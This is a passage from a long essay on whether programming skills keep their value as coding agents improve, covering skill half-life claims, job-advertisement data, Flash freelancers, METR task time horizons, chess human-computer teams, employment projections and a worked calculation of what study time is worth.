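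Working by hand takes more time. Goedecke speculates that engineers may eventually need to spend 20% of their time studying their code, much as doctors take courses to keep up. If agents double an engineer's output, an engineer who did this would still produce 1.6 times as much as before. That might be worthwhile for an employer who expects her to stay for ten years and repair the system when it breaks. But one who expects her to leave next year would be paying for skills that a competitor will use, so she may have to practise in her own time.

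A test without AI gives people a reason to practise without it. Yao can't tell whether programming competitions only select people who already practise properly or also lead people to do so, but a student who knows she will have to compete without AI has an obvious motive. In 2026, an MIT committee suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment prohibits it. Coding interviews have given job applicants a similar motive, but it will weaken if more hiring managers drop those interviews, as Rieseberg has.

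## How fast does knowledge of a particular tool lose its value?

A programmer can practise a skill every day and still find that employers no longer want it. In 2010 many people earned a living from Adobe Flash, a set of tools for making animations, games and advertisements that ran in web browsers. Ten years later Adobe stopped supporting it. If programming skill consists mostly of knowledge of particular tools, a skilled programmer has to keep learning new ones to maintain her advantage over a vibe coder.

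Programmers have to learn new tools more often than almost anyone else, but the best evidence suggests that technical careers hold their value much better than consultants and training companies claim. They often say that technical skills lose half their value every two and a half years, a figure that doesn't seem to rest on any measurement.

### What a half-life means

The half-life of a skill is the time it takes to lose half its market value. If a skill is worth V₀ today and loses value at a constant rate δ, its value after t years is V₀ × e^(−δt). Its half-life is therefore ln 2/δ, or about 0.693/δ.

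Suppose an employer pays a developer an extra $8,000 a year because she knows a particular framework, a ready-made structure for building programs. If δ is 0.277, the half-life is 2.5 years, so her extra pay falls to $4,000 after 2.5 years, $2,000 after five and $500 after ten. With a half-life of five years, it would still be $2,000 after ten.

Knowledge with a half-life of 2.5 years loses about 24% of its value each year. If that applied to everything a programmer knows, she would have to replace nearly a quarter of her knowledge every year to stay level.

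The formula assumes that knowledge of a tool loses value steadily from the first day, which is rarely the case. Ambysoft, a software consultant's website, estimates that demand for skills in a language such as Java or C# stays high for five to ten years and then dwindles. The formula also treats value as a single number, but the number of jobs and the pay for each can change separately, as they did with Flash.

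### Where the two-and-a-half-year figure comes from

Daniel (2024), in *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, traces the idea to a 1969 paper. A professor at the Philadelphia College of Textiles and Science used the rate at which course names changed in five engineering programmes to estimate how fast engineers' knowledge became obsolete. A course can change its name and still teach much the same thing, so this was a weak basis even for engineers.

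Later figures had less support. In 2011 Eric Bloom, who coached IT managers, said a technical worker's skills would be half as marketable in two years. itwbennett reported his claim in *Your Tech Skills Have a Two Year Half-Life*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, and one reader replied that it might be true of certain products but not of Java. In TD Magazine's *John Seely Brown* (2013), Brown, a former chief scientist of Xerox, put the half-life of a skill at about five years, citing his own book.

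The World Economic Forum's *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017) used the same number without giving data or a source, in a sentence that begins "If the half-life of a job skill is about five years". IBM's *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap* (LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) said that the half-life "is estimated to be five years and even shorter for technical skills". Its only reference for this is the World Economic Forum article, which doesn't say that technical skills decay faster.

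According to a summary by Augustine (2024), the Harvard Business Review article *Reskilling in the Age of AI* (Tamayo, Doumi and colleagues, 2023) puts the average half-life of skills at under five years, and "as low as two and a half years" in some tech fields. BCG's wording is "half that in some tech fields", so the second number may not have been calculated separately. BCG and Harvard researchers had interviewed leaders at almost 40 organisations about retraining, but such interviews can't show how fast a skill loses value.

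Companies that sell training software have since repeated the number, and one of them, 360Learning, credits it to IBM. The 2019 IBM report gives no figure for technical skills, though IBM may have published one elsewhere. Gartner's *What AI in the Workforce Actually Means for Your Organization* forecasts that the half-life of technical skills will fall from eight years to as little as two by 2030. If eight years is right for technical skills in general, a half-life of two and a half years can only describe unusual cases.

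### What 23 million job advertisements show

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measured how much employers' requirements changed between 2007 and 2019. It used nearly 23 million online job advertisements, which named about 15,000 different skills.

Each occupation's score measures how much the skills listed in its job advertisements changed between 2007 and 2019. The score adds up the change in the share of advertisements mentioning each skill, counting rises and falls alike. Suppose mentions of Flash in web developers' advertisements fell from 30% to zero, mentions of Python rose from 10% to 50%, and mentions of databases stayed at 60%. The score would be 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. Real scores are higher because they cover many more skills. The average was 3.0. School teachers scored 1.6, and computer occupations scored 4.8, the highest of any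 group.

Employers added new skill requirements much more often than they dropped old ones. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or far rarer in 2007. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for these jobs asked for a skill that had disappeared or become at most a fifth as common by 2019.

This is hard to reconcile with a typical half-life of two and a half years. A skill whose mentions halved that often would have lost 96% of them in 12 years, easily enough to count as obsolete. If technical skills generally decayed that fast, most advertisements for computing jobs should have contained at least one obsolete skill, since the average advertisement listed nine skills.

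However, these figures count mentions of skills, not pay, and they miss some of the change within each skill. An employer who asked for Java in both years may have wanted knowledge of quite different versions and libraries. Detailed knowledge of a tool therefore probably loses value faster than these figures suggest.

Experienced workers also had to learn new tools. About 41% of advertisements for computer and engineering jobs required a new skill, whether they asked for no experience or for 12 years of it. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs that required at least four years of experience.

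### How the pay advantage shrinks with age

Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than a comparison group that included education and humanities graduates, and by age 50 they earned 33% more. Their advantage shrank by about a quarter in roughly 25 years, much more slowly than if it had halved every two and a half years.

In an earlier draft, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, Deming and Noray (2018) made the stronger claim that the return to applied technical degrees falls by more than half within ten years. In the published version, a fall of that size appears only among people who work in technical jobs without a technical degree, whose advantage shrinks from about 40% to 20% within a decade.

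Deming and Noray explain the pattern with a model in which workers learn on the job while the job changes around them. A worker starts with H units of skill, gains a units a year, and loses a share Δ of her value each year to changes in the work. After t years, her pay is proportional to:

(H + at) × (1 − Δ)ᵗ

If H is 10 and a is 1, she learns enough in ten years to double her skill. Her pay rises by 63% in a career where Δ is 2%, but by only 20% where Δ is 5%, although she learns just as much in both. The faster-changing career may still pay more overall if it starts at a higher wage.

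The model is one of several possible explanations. Deming and Noray acknowledge that careers also differ in their training and chances of promotion. In their main data, they compare people of different ages in 2009–2017, so the 50-year-olds had studied very different computer science from the 25-year-olds. Many people also leave technical work, mostly for management. The share of computer science and engineering graduates in computer and engineering occupations falls from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50.

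Rapid change used to favour young workers. In the 1980s, when personal computers spread through offices, workers aged 23 to 26 in technical jobs earned a premium of around 20% relative to older ones, up from almost nothing in the mid-1970s. With coding agents, the youngest developers have lost ground instead. One possible reason is that recent graduates in the 1980s knew new tools that older colleagues didn't, whereas most of what a graduate has just learned is now already available from an agent.

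### What happened to Flash programmers

On 29 April 2010, Steve Jobs announced in an open letter that Apple would not support Flash on iPhones and iPads. *The death of a technical skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) uses records from an online freelance marketplace to study what happened to Flash specialists. The paper's 2020 draft gives more detail.

Learning Flash took months or even years. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of jobs on the marketplace that required it fell by more than 80%. If the fall was steady, the number of jobs had a half-life of about 2.2 years at most. Yet hourly pay for Flash work stayed about the same, and employers didn't receive more applications per job or find jobs easier to fill. The freelancers who stayed with Flash went from about 40 hours of this work a month each to nearly 60.

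Average wages can stay high if only the best people remain, so Horton and Tambe also followed individuals. They compared 1,397 freelancers who had used Flash with 1,342 similar ones who had worked only with other skills. Across all their work, the Flash group's hourly pay didn't fall relative to the others'. Their hours may have fallen, by about 10% on average and 20% for someone who had worked only in Flash, but these estimates are imprecise. Those who had relied most on Flash applied for more jobs, and for jobs less like their old ones, when Flash jobs were still plentiful.

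The averages combine age groups that fared differently. Younger workers' pay rose slightly, while older workers seem to have lost both pay and hours. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* finds that young developers with other skills to fall back on moved away from the skill fastest. Someone near the end of her career has less time to benefit from learning a replacement, so continuing to rely on the old skill can be sensible even if she earns less.

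### Why switching protected their pay

Freelancers gain experience from a job as well as pay. Once Flash had no future, experience with it was worth much less, so a Flash job had to pay more to remain equally attractive.

Suppose experienced programmers earn $50 an hour whatever tool they use, and beginners earn $40 because they are 80% as productive. A newcomer expects to work for two periods, and Flash will disappear after the first. If she starts with Flash, she will earn $40 in both periods because she will have to learn a new tool in the second, whereas a tool that lasts would pay her $40 and then $50. She will choose Flash only if it pays at least $10 an hour more in the first period. As long as employers still need some newcomers to learn Flash, pay for Flash work can rise while the jobs disappear.

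If demand drops so far that employers need no new specialists, pay can fall, but not below $40, because a specialist could earn that by starting again with another tool.

This protection depends on work with the other tools still paying $50. Horton and Tambe assume that the market for other skills is so large that Flash programmers can join it without lowering anyone's wages. That was reasonable in 2010, when fewer than 2,000 people on the marketplace had worked with Flash and more than 250,000 had applied for any job.

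Coding agents write Python, Java and Rust, so they could lower demand for all three skills at once. If pay for experienced programmers fell to $30 in every language, a beginner would earn $24, and that would become the least a specialist would accept. Learning another language would no longer help her, so she would need to fall back on work outside programming or on software work that agents hadn't affected.

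This has not happened to programmers as a whole, since employment of older developers has grown. But employment of young workers, who fared best in the Flash episode, is falling in customer service as well as software, so some of their obvious alternatives are shrinking too.

Agents may also make it easier to switch languages. If an agent lets a Java programmer do useful work in Rust within a week, a beginner in Rust might earn $48 instead of $40, and a specialist in a dying language would lose very little by switching. But employers would also have less reason to pay extra for someone who already knew Rust.

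### How long does it pay to know an AI tool?

In 2023, people called prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to an AI model, the job of the future, with salaries above $335,000. Two years later it was obsolete as a separate job, according to Docebo's *The half life of a career is short and getting shorter*. Docebo sells training software, so it benefits when people think their skills are going out of date.

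Employers may still want a skill after its job title disappears. Many software job ads now mention AI, and Anthropic's interviewers bring up skill with AI tools more often than they used to. Employers probably came to expect prompting from people they hired for other work, which helps an accountant who prompts well but not someone who can only prompt.

Some techniques have lasted about as long as the job title. In 2022, researchers found that language models answered arithmetic and logic problems much better if the request included the words "Let's think step by step". In September 2024, OpenAI released a model trained to reason before answering, and users of such models no longer needed the phrase.

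Knowledge of where a model fails can expire even sooner. Hume built a hiring test around the weak points of Claude Opus 4, but it lasted only until Opus 4.5 arrived several months later. People often rely on the same kind of knowledge when they write an agent's standing instructions or divide work among several agents. For example, Sumner had to tell his reviewing agents to reject empty placeholders, but nobody will need that instruction once agents stop leaving them.

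A trick that works on one model may do little for another, even when both are current. When Wu and colleagues tried a one-sentence security reminder, it nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate but barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Elaborate prompts can also backfire, as Deng and colleagues found with detailed technical requests.

Better models should make most of these workarounds unnecessary, but they can't supply facts that only the user has. Somebody has to tell the hairdresser's agent that colouring takes two hours, or that one of her staff doesn't work on Mondays. A better agent might ask her, so she would need less skill at writing requests, but she would still have to know the answers.

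A vibe coder whose main advantage is knowing the quirks of this year's agent is in a weak position, because people who start next year may get the same results without learning those quirks. Skilled programmers' knowledge of agents loses its value just as fast, but they have other knowledge to rely on.

### Knowledge that outlasts the tool

Engineers often distinguish between knowledge of particular tools and knowledge of the ideas behind them. In the blog post *Why Half Your Skills Expire Every Few Years*, an engineer counts data structures (ways of organising information in a program) and algorithms among the things that last, but expects the inner workings of a framework such as React to matter for only a few years. This is an opinion, but it fits Deming and Noray's finding that about a third of the change in job requirements came from specific software.

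The Moltbook leak involved both kinds of knowledge. Knowing the name and location of Supabase's Row Level Security setting will be useless if Supabase redesigns its product or turns the protection on by default. The principle that a key anyone can find must not open restricted records applies to any database. Similarly, a programmer who has debugged a double booking will suspect the same cause when she sees another in a language she has never used.

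People usually learn general ideas through a particular tool, so some of what they learn stays useful after the tool falls out of use. A former Flash user told Fortune (2017) that learning a programming language "is a skill in and of itself". Horton and Tambe's wage estimates give this some support. Extra experience with Flash raised the Flash freelancers' pay for other work by about two thirds as much as the same proportional increase in other experience. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that much of what these people knew was not specific to Flash.

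It is also hard to predict which tools will last. Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data across many computers, was among the fastest-growing skills in the job advertisements Deming and Noray studied. *The Half-Life of Technical Skills* (2025) reports that very few organisations were investing in it by 2025. Knowledge of Hadoop's settings had lost most of its value, but anyone who had learned how to split a calculation among many machines could use the idea elsewhere.

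Daniel argues that most skills employers want are durable. He cites an analysis of 80 million job postings in which seven of the ten most requested skills, many of them soft skills such as communication, appeared year after year. But employers can ask for communication in every advertisement without paying extra for it. Justina Nixon-Saintil, an IBM executive, told Fortune (2025) that the premium is now on judgment and critical thinking, "not the tech skills". LaPrade and colleagues reported in 2019 that executives ranked soft skills above technical ones, so executives were at least stating this preference before coding agents arrived.

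Knowledge that changes slowly can still lose its value if a machine can apply it. The rules of addition didn't change when electronic calculators arrived, but employers stopped paying comptometer operators to add. Data structures and algorithms are in every computer science textbook, and agents handle them well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from practice. If they are right, knowing how to track down a strange fault in a running system may hold its value better than knowing how a sorting algorithm works, even though neither is going out of date.

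Domain expertise changes too. Deming and Noray found that healthcare employers had begun asking for knowledge of ICD-10, a classification system used in American medical billing since 2015. A billing clerk who had memorised the old codes found part of her knowledge obsolete that year. But she still understood what doctors record and why insurers reject a claim, so she could tell a programmer what the new software had to do, as she could now tell an agent.

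## Would a skilled programmer's advantage survive agents that need little supervision?

Employers have reason to prefer a skilled programmer to a vibe coder largely because agents make mistakes. Agents leave security holes, guess wrong about what a customer meant, and sometimes can't fix their own bugs. But they can now finish much longer jobs on their own than they could a year ago. If they come to need little supervision, the ability to check their work may lose much of its value.

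### How long a task can an agent finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long successful attempts take. It then gives an agent the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

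*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at seven months for 2019 to 2025. If the faster pace continues, the horizon will be about 270 hours a year from now, or nearly seven working weeks. At the older pace, it would be about 90 hours.

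The growth rate of agents' time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

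A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. With a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, 91% of the time on tasks of 2.7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. In the earlier example where a failure cost $100,000, a worker had to succeed 91% of the time to be worth hiring, so that employer could leave this agent alone only on tasks of up to 2.7 hours.

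Running the agent again doesn't always fix a failure. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Someone who can tell in advance which jobs an agent will fail at can break them into smaller tasks or do them herself.

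### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score those in the main suite. The hairdresser never mentions that two customers must not get the same slot, but a test based on the booking form would include that rule in its instructions, and the scoring program would check it.

The people METR times on its tasks also know no more about the project than a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who has worked on the same system for years remembers why a strange piece of code is there and whom to ask about it, so she might finish a 27-hour task in ten hours. An agent that matches a newcomer may therefore be much less useful than she is.

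Failing one of these tests doesn't harm anyone either, but when a real booking form leaks phone numbers, somebody has to tell the customers and answer to the regulator. The salon would still have that responsibility even if its agent rarely failed.

METR has begun to include work that requires more judgment in its tests. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

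Figures from inside AI companies suggest that real work is harder for agents than METR's tests. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depend heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

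Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's measure are therefore far too optimistic. Extrapolating that measure, he estimates that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about nine minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

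Naam's comparison uses an estimate of METR's measure rather than METR's own results. He also discusses the objections that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Still, he seems right about his main point, that an agent that can do a day's work from perfect instructions may need help within minutes without them.

### Three futures for the two workers

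Agents might keep taking on longer jobs but **still need someone who can check code**. Skilled programmers would then keep their premium as long as the number of projects each could direct grew faster than their lead over vibe coders in success rate shrank. Vibe coders would get work where failures do little harm. Nobody could read everything an agent wrote in a 270-hour job, so programmers would spend more time deciding what to test and working out why a fix had failed. Employers would want people who had already diagnosed many such failures, and beginners would have few chances to gain that experience.

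Or agents might eventually **need only a clear statement of the problem**. An accountant could write down her reconciliation rules and get back a secure, working tool. Employers would stop paying for the ability to read code, but they would not hire vibe coders in the programmers' place, because the accountant knows her rules better than any vibe coder does and would make the tool herself as part of her job.

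Skilled programmers would still have some advantage if they were better at stating problems. They are used to asking what should happen when a payment arrives twice or a customer cancels halfway through a booking. But an agent could learn to ask those questions too. A programmer who had spent ten years on insurance software would probably do better than one who had moved between industries, because she would also know the insurance business well.

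In Anthropic's sessions, the gap between software workers and people outside software stayed about the same over seven months. If skilled programmers' advantage were already shrinking, that gap should have narrowed, though seven months is a short time.

Finally, agents might **need almost no direction**. An agent could notice that the salon was losing money on missed appointments, suggest taking deposits, build the payment page and keep it running. The salon would need neither a programmer nor a vibe coder, and few firms would hire anyone to build software. Programmers would lose more than vibe coders, since they have well-paid jobs to lose. Some might be paid to take responsibility for important systems, but employers might choose them more for their licence or reputation than for their programming skill.

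The cost of running agents could delay this. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day, about what a typical US software developer earns in two months. But these researchers are unusually heavy users, and agents with the same abilities generally get cheaper over time.

### Programmers and earlier automation

People have been predicting the end of programming since the 1950s. In 1954 the IBM team developing Fortran wrote that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Some organisations then employed coders only to translate programmers' plans into machine instructions, and compilers like Fortran's gradually eliminated that job. But people who could plan a program got more done, and many more organisations could afford to have programs written.

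Later inventors tried to do without programmers. COBOL, designed in 1959, used English words partly so that managers could follow it. Few managers wrote any, and in April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for COBOL programmers to help with the state's old systems. In 1981 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, a book about fourth-generation languages, which let a user describe the report she wants instead of listing the steps for producing it. Office workers did take over many simple reports. But firms still needed specialists for larger systems, and programmers had to learn SQL, the best-known language of this kind.

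Spreadsheets are the closest precedent for vibe coding. Before VisiCalc appeared in 1979, a manager who wanted a computer to forecast sales usually needed a programmer. Afterwards she could build the model herself. In 2005 Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers projected that 55 million Americans would be using spreadsheets or databases at work by 2012, compared with fewer than three million professional programmers. Most of these people didn't get a new job out of it, because employers came to expect accountants and analysts to know spreadsheets. Spreadsheet users also made mistakes that nobody checked for. In 2013 a graduate student found that two well-known economists had accidentally left five countries out of an average.

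No-code tools such as Wix and Bubble let people assemble websites and applications from ready-made parts. They replaced some simple freelance work, but it is hard to say how many jobs they eliminated, because businesses were also moving online and wanted more complicated sites. Official projections still show the number of US web developers growing by 3.8% between 2025 and 2035, according to Wagedex.

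The US government counted more than 300,000 computer programmers in 1980 and more than 700,000 around 2000. It now counts far fewer programmers, but also 1.7 million software developers. The categories have changed, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the people who did well were evidently those who could do more than turn specifications into code.

This history is good evidence that there will be more software, but much weaker evidence that people will build it. Fortran didn't eliminate debugging, so as programs got cheaper and customers wanted more of them, somebody had to debug the new ones. An agent can do much of that extra work itself. Earlier tools also had fixed limits. A programmer who lost simple work to spreadsheets in 1985 could move to operating systems or databases, which spreadsheets couldn't replace her in building. Agents improve at most kinds of programming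 at once, and within months, whereas programmers had years to move from assembly language to Fortran.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Pessimists also have a historical example, from chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. The computers had offset most of Kasparov's advantage.

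In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Using three ordinary computers, they finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their method of working with the machines. For a while, people cited the result as proof that a person and a computer together would beat either alone. The result is encouraging for vibe coders because the winners knew much less about chess than their opponents did.

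The advantage didn't last. Teams were still competitive with unaided programs in 2014, but in a large freestyle event in 2017 a program playing alone came first and the best team came third. That December, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the leading program Stockfish without losing any of 100 games. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think about each move, nearly all games are now draws. A strong player may still contribute something, but rarely enough to change the result.

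Programming could go the same way wherever a computer can check whether the work is right. The rules of chess define a win, so AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn from every result. Some software work can be checked in a similar way, such as making a program faster without changing its output, or moving Bun to Rust with a million checks to pass. People will probably stop adding much to this kind of work before other kinds.

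Other software has no fixed definition of success, unlike chess. No test can settle whether the salon should charge a deposit. Its owner has to decide, and she may change her mind after a regular customer complains. This protects the salon owner more than it protects programmers, because she can decide about deposits without knowing how to program.

Chess players can still earn a living because people like to watch other people play, but hardly anyone will pay extra for a booking form just because a person wrote it.

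### Forecasts and what has happened since

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told The Economist on 20 January 2026 that within six to twelve months AI models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers did at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. Small (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* that Amodei wasn't completely certain how fast this would happen. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. Fortune's version is a stronger claim, because engineers who hand over most of their old tasks may still have plenty to do.

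By early December, more than ten of the twelve months had passed. Amodei was right about writing code, at least at his own company, where Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. His "maybe all" looks wrong so far, because Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, likewise says that people there still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Software engineers are not obsolete either, since employers still advertise for them, though they hire far fewer than in 2022.

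Other executives Fortune met at Davos that week disagreed with Amodei. The head of one AI start-up expected AI to create more jobs than it replaced. It is too early to check this prediction, and the evidence on young workers doesn't support it yet.

Forecasts of what agents can do are easier to check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her 14 January forecast of the longest time horizon by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her median. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but the January forecast seems to have been good.

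Official US projections are much calmer. They come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with some figures republished by Wagedex, TechInformed and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*:

| Projection period | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | −9.6% | +17.9% |
| 2024–34 | −6% | +16% |
| 2025–35 | −7.3% | +10% |

The bureau greatly underestimated the decline in the number of programmers. It projected a fall of 6% over the ten years from 2024, but the number fell by 16% in the year to May 2025, although some programmers may only have changed job titles. Its projection for developers has been more accurate so far. It projected growth of 16% over the decade, or about 1.5% a year, and its count rose by 1.4% between 2024 and 2025.

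Even so, the bureau now projects 1,892,600 developers in 2035, 68,800 fewer than it previously projected for 2034. It still expects their number to grow more than three times as fast as employment overall, because companies will want more software for AI, robotics and computer security.

Developers have the better outlook largely because their job is broader. The Labor Department, quoted by Vault, says companies are using AI and other technologies to automate repetitive programming tasks, while developers take over some of the harder ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says developers need a strong programming background, even though writing code is not their main responsibility.

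These projections assume that AI will change employment slowly. According to TechInformed, Anthropic's economists found that an occupation's projected growth through 2034 was only 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of its tasks that people already use Claude for. Programmers had the highest share, at 75%, which would correspond to growth only 4.5 points lower than in an occupation with a share of zero. The bureau's projected gain of 174,700 developers by 2035 would be very unlikely if agents came to need almost no direction before then.

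## What is worth learning now?

Learning to program well takes years, and someone starting today can't be sure that agents will still need programmers by the time she finishes. She can treat the decision as an investment, weighing the hours she would spend against the extra pay she expects and how long it would last.

### What an hour of study is worth

Suppose a skill initially adds w to a person's yearly pay and then loses value at a rate δ, which is about 0.693 divided by its half-life in years. She discounts future pay at a rate r, because she would rather have a dollar today than a dollar next year. All the extra pay the skill will ever bring is then worth about this much to her today:

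w/(r + δ)

The figures in this example are invented. Two skills each add $10,000 to yearly pay at first, and r is 5%. Knowledge of a particular AI tool takes 100 hours to learn and has a half-life of one year. Programming fundamentals, such as how to structure data and trace a fault, take 1,000 hours and have a half-life of ten years. The last two columns include a 30% yearly chance that agents end the value of both skills, which adds 0.30 to r + δ. (A risk that runs continuously at that rate comes to a 26% chance within the first year.)

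| Skill | Value today | Per hour of study | Value with the 30% risk | Per hour of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | $13,500 | $135 | $9,600 | $96 |
| Fundamentals | $84,000 | $84 | $24,000 | $24 |

The tool is worth learning even though it loses half its value in a year, because it takes so little time to learn. But if a new tool replaces it after a year, spending another 100 hours to learn that one will only raise her extra pay from $5,000 back to $10,000, which is worth about $67 an hour. If she does this every year for ten years, she will have spent as many hours on tools as on the fundamentals. Learning ten tools at once wouldn't earn her an extra $100,000 either, since most of them do the same job.

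The 30% risk reduces the tool's value by 29% and the fundamentals' value by 72%, because most of the return on long study comes later. If she values her time at $40 an hour, the fundamentals are worth learning only if she puts the risk below about 13% a year, which means she expects agents to take at least seven to eight years, on average, to make the skill worthless. Two sensible people with different forecasts could therefore make opposite choices.

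### What the formula leaves out

Fundamentals make later tools quicker to learn. If understanding programming cuts the time someone needs to learn each year's new tool from 100 hours to 50, she saves 500 hours over ten years, half the time she spent learning the fundamentals. That saving is also a made-up figure, but Flash programmers seem to have kept much of the value of their experience when they switched to other tools.

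Learning the fundamentals also keeps other careers open. Someone who has studied computer science can move into data analysis, security or teaching if programming jobs disappear, while knowing one AI tool's settings qualifies her for very little. That flexibility is most useful to someone unsure how the job market will change, though it is less useful if agents also do those other jobs well.

But the formula assumes that she starts earning the extra pay at once. If she needs two years to find a job, the tool loses 77% of its value before she earns anything from it, and the fundamentals lose 21%, or 57% with the 30% risk included.

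### Advice for and against learning to program

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose company DeepLearning.AI teaches online courses, is probably the best-known advocate of learning to code with AI. In *Learn the Language of Software*, Ng (2025) writes that telling people not to learn programming will be seen as "some of the worst career advice ever given". He argues that each time programming became easier, as when keyboards replaced punch cards, more people had reason to learn it. In the 1960s the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon thought the programming occupation was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, but it has grown enormously since. This is a fair warning about confident predictions, but Ng's comparison may not apply to agents, because they may not need a programmer as punch cards and keyboards did.

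Ng's other, better argument is that marketers, analysts and recruiters who know some code can direct an agent more precisely. His example is a course that needed background images. He got poor results from Midjourney, an AI image generator, but a collaborator who had studied art history did much better because he could ask for a particular style, palette or period. The Zurich experiment, in which students who knew more computer science did better at vibe coding, modestly supports this argument. But Ng's company benefits when people take up coding, and the letter advertises a course on coding with agents.

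Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the opposite advice at a summit in Dubai in February 2024. He said it was no longer vital for children to learn to program, because companies like his should make computers that anyone can instruct in ordinary language. He recommended learning a field such as biology, manufacturing or farming instead. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes him calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". He expects the benefits of AI to go to people with domain expertise.

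Huang's advice would be right if agents came to need only a clear statement of the problem. For now, people who can't program release software with faults they can't detect. Expertise in biology also takes years to acquire, and agents may get a good deal better at biology in that time. Like Ng, Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia's sales depend on people believing that AI can do this kind of work.

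In *What do coders do after AI?*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) doubts that more study will save the jobs of many current programmers, though he doesn't tell anyone to avoid programming. He distinguishes a large group who took up coding as a stable, well-paid job from a smaller group who would code anyway. He expects employers to cut the first group hardest, because agents can produce the standard business code it writes, and he thinks neither another programming language nor a new certificate will protect them. Dash offers no data for this, but agents do write all the common languages, which supports his point about learning another one.

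### Students are leaving computer science

Enrolment in computer and information science at US four-year institutions was 12.4% lower in fall 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). It dropped by 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed, and health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year institutions, so students are choosing other subjects. The decline seems to be speeding up, since the yearly drop at four-year institutions was 8.4% in the centre's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026).

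Some of these students have moved to related fields. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025 and were growing quickly, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Students usually take a few years to respond to job market changes, but a Goldman Sachs analysis quoted by Fortune (2026) suggests they may be moving faster this time because AI gets so much attention.

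They have some reason to worry. Techstrong.it gives the New York Fed's figures for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The underemployed are those in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

| Subject | Median early-career pay | Underemployed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | $58,000 | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 47.1% | 5.1% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 19.1% | 7.0% |
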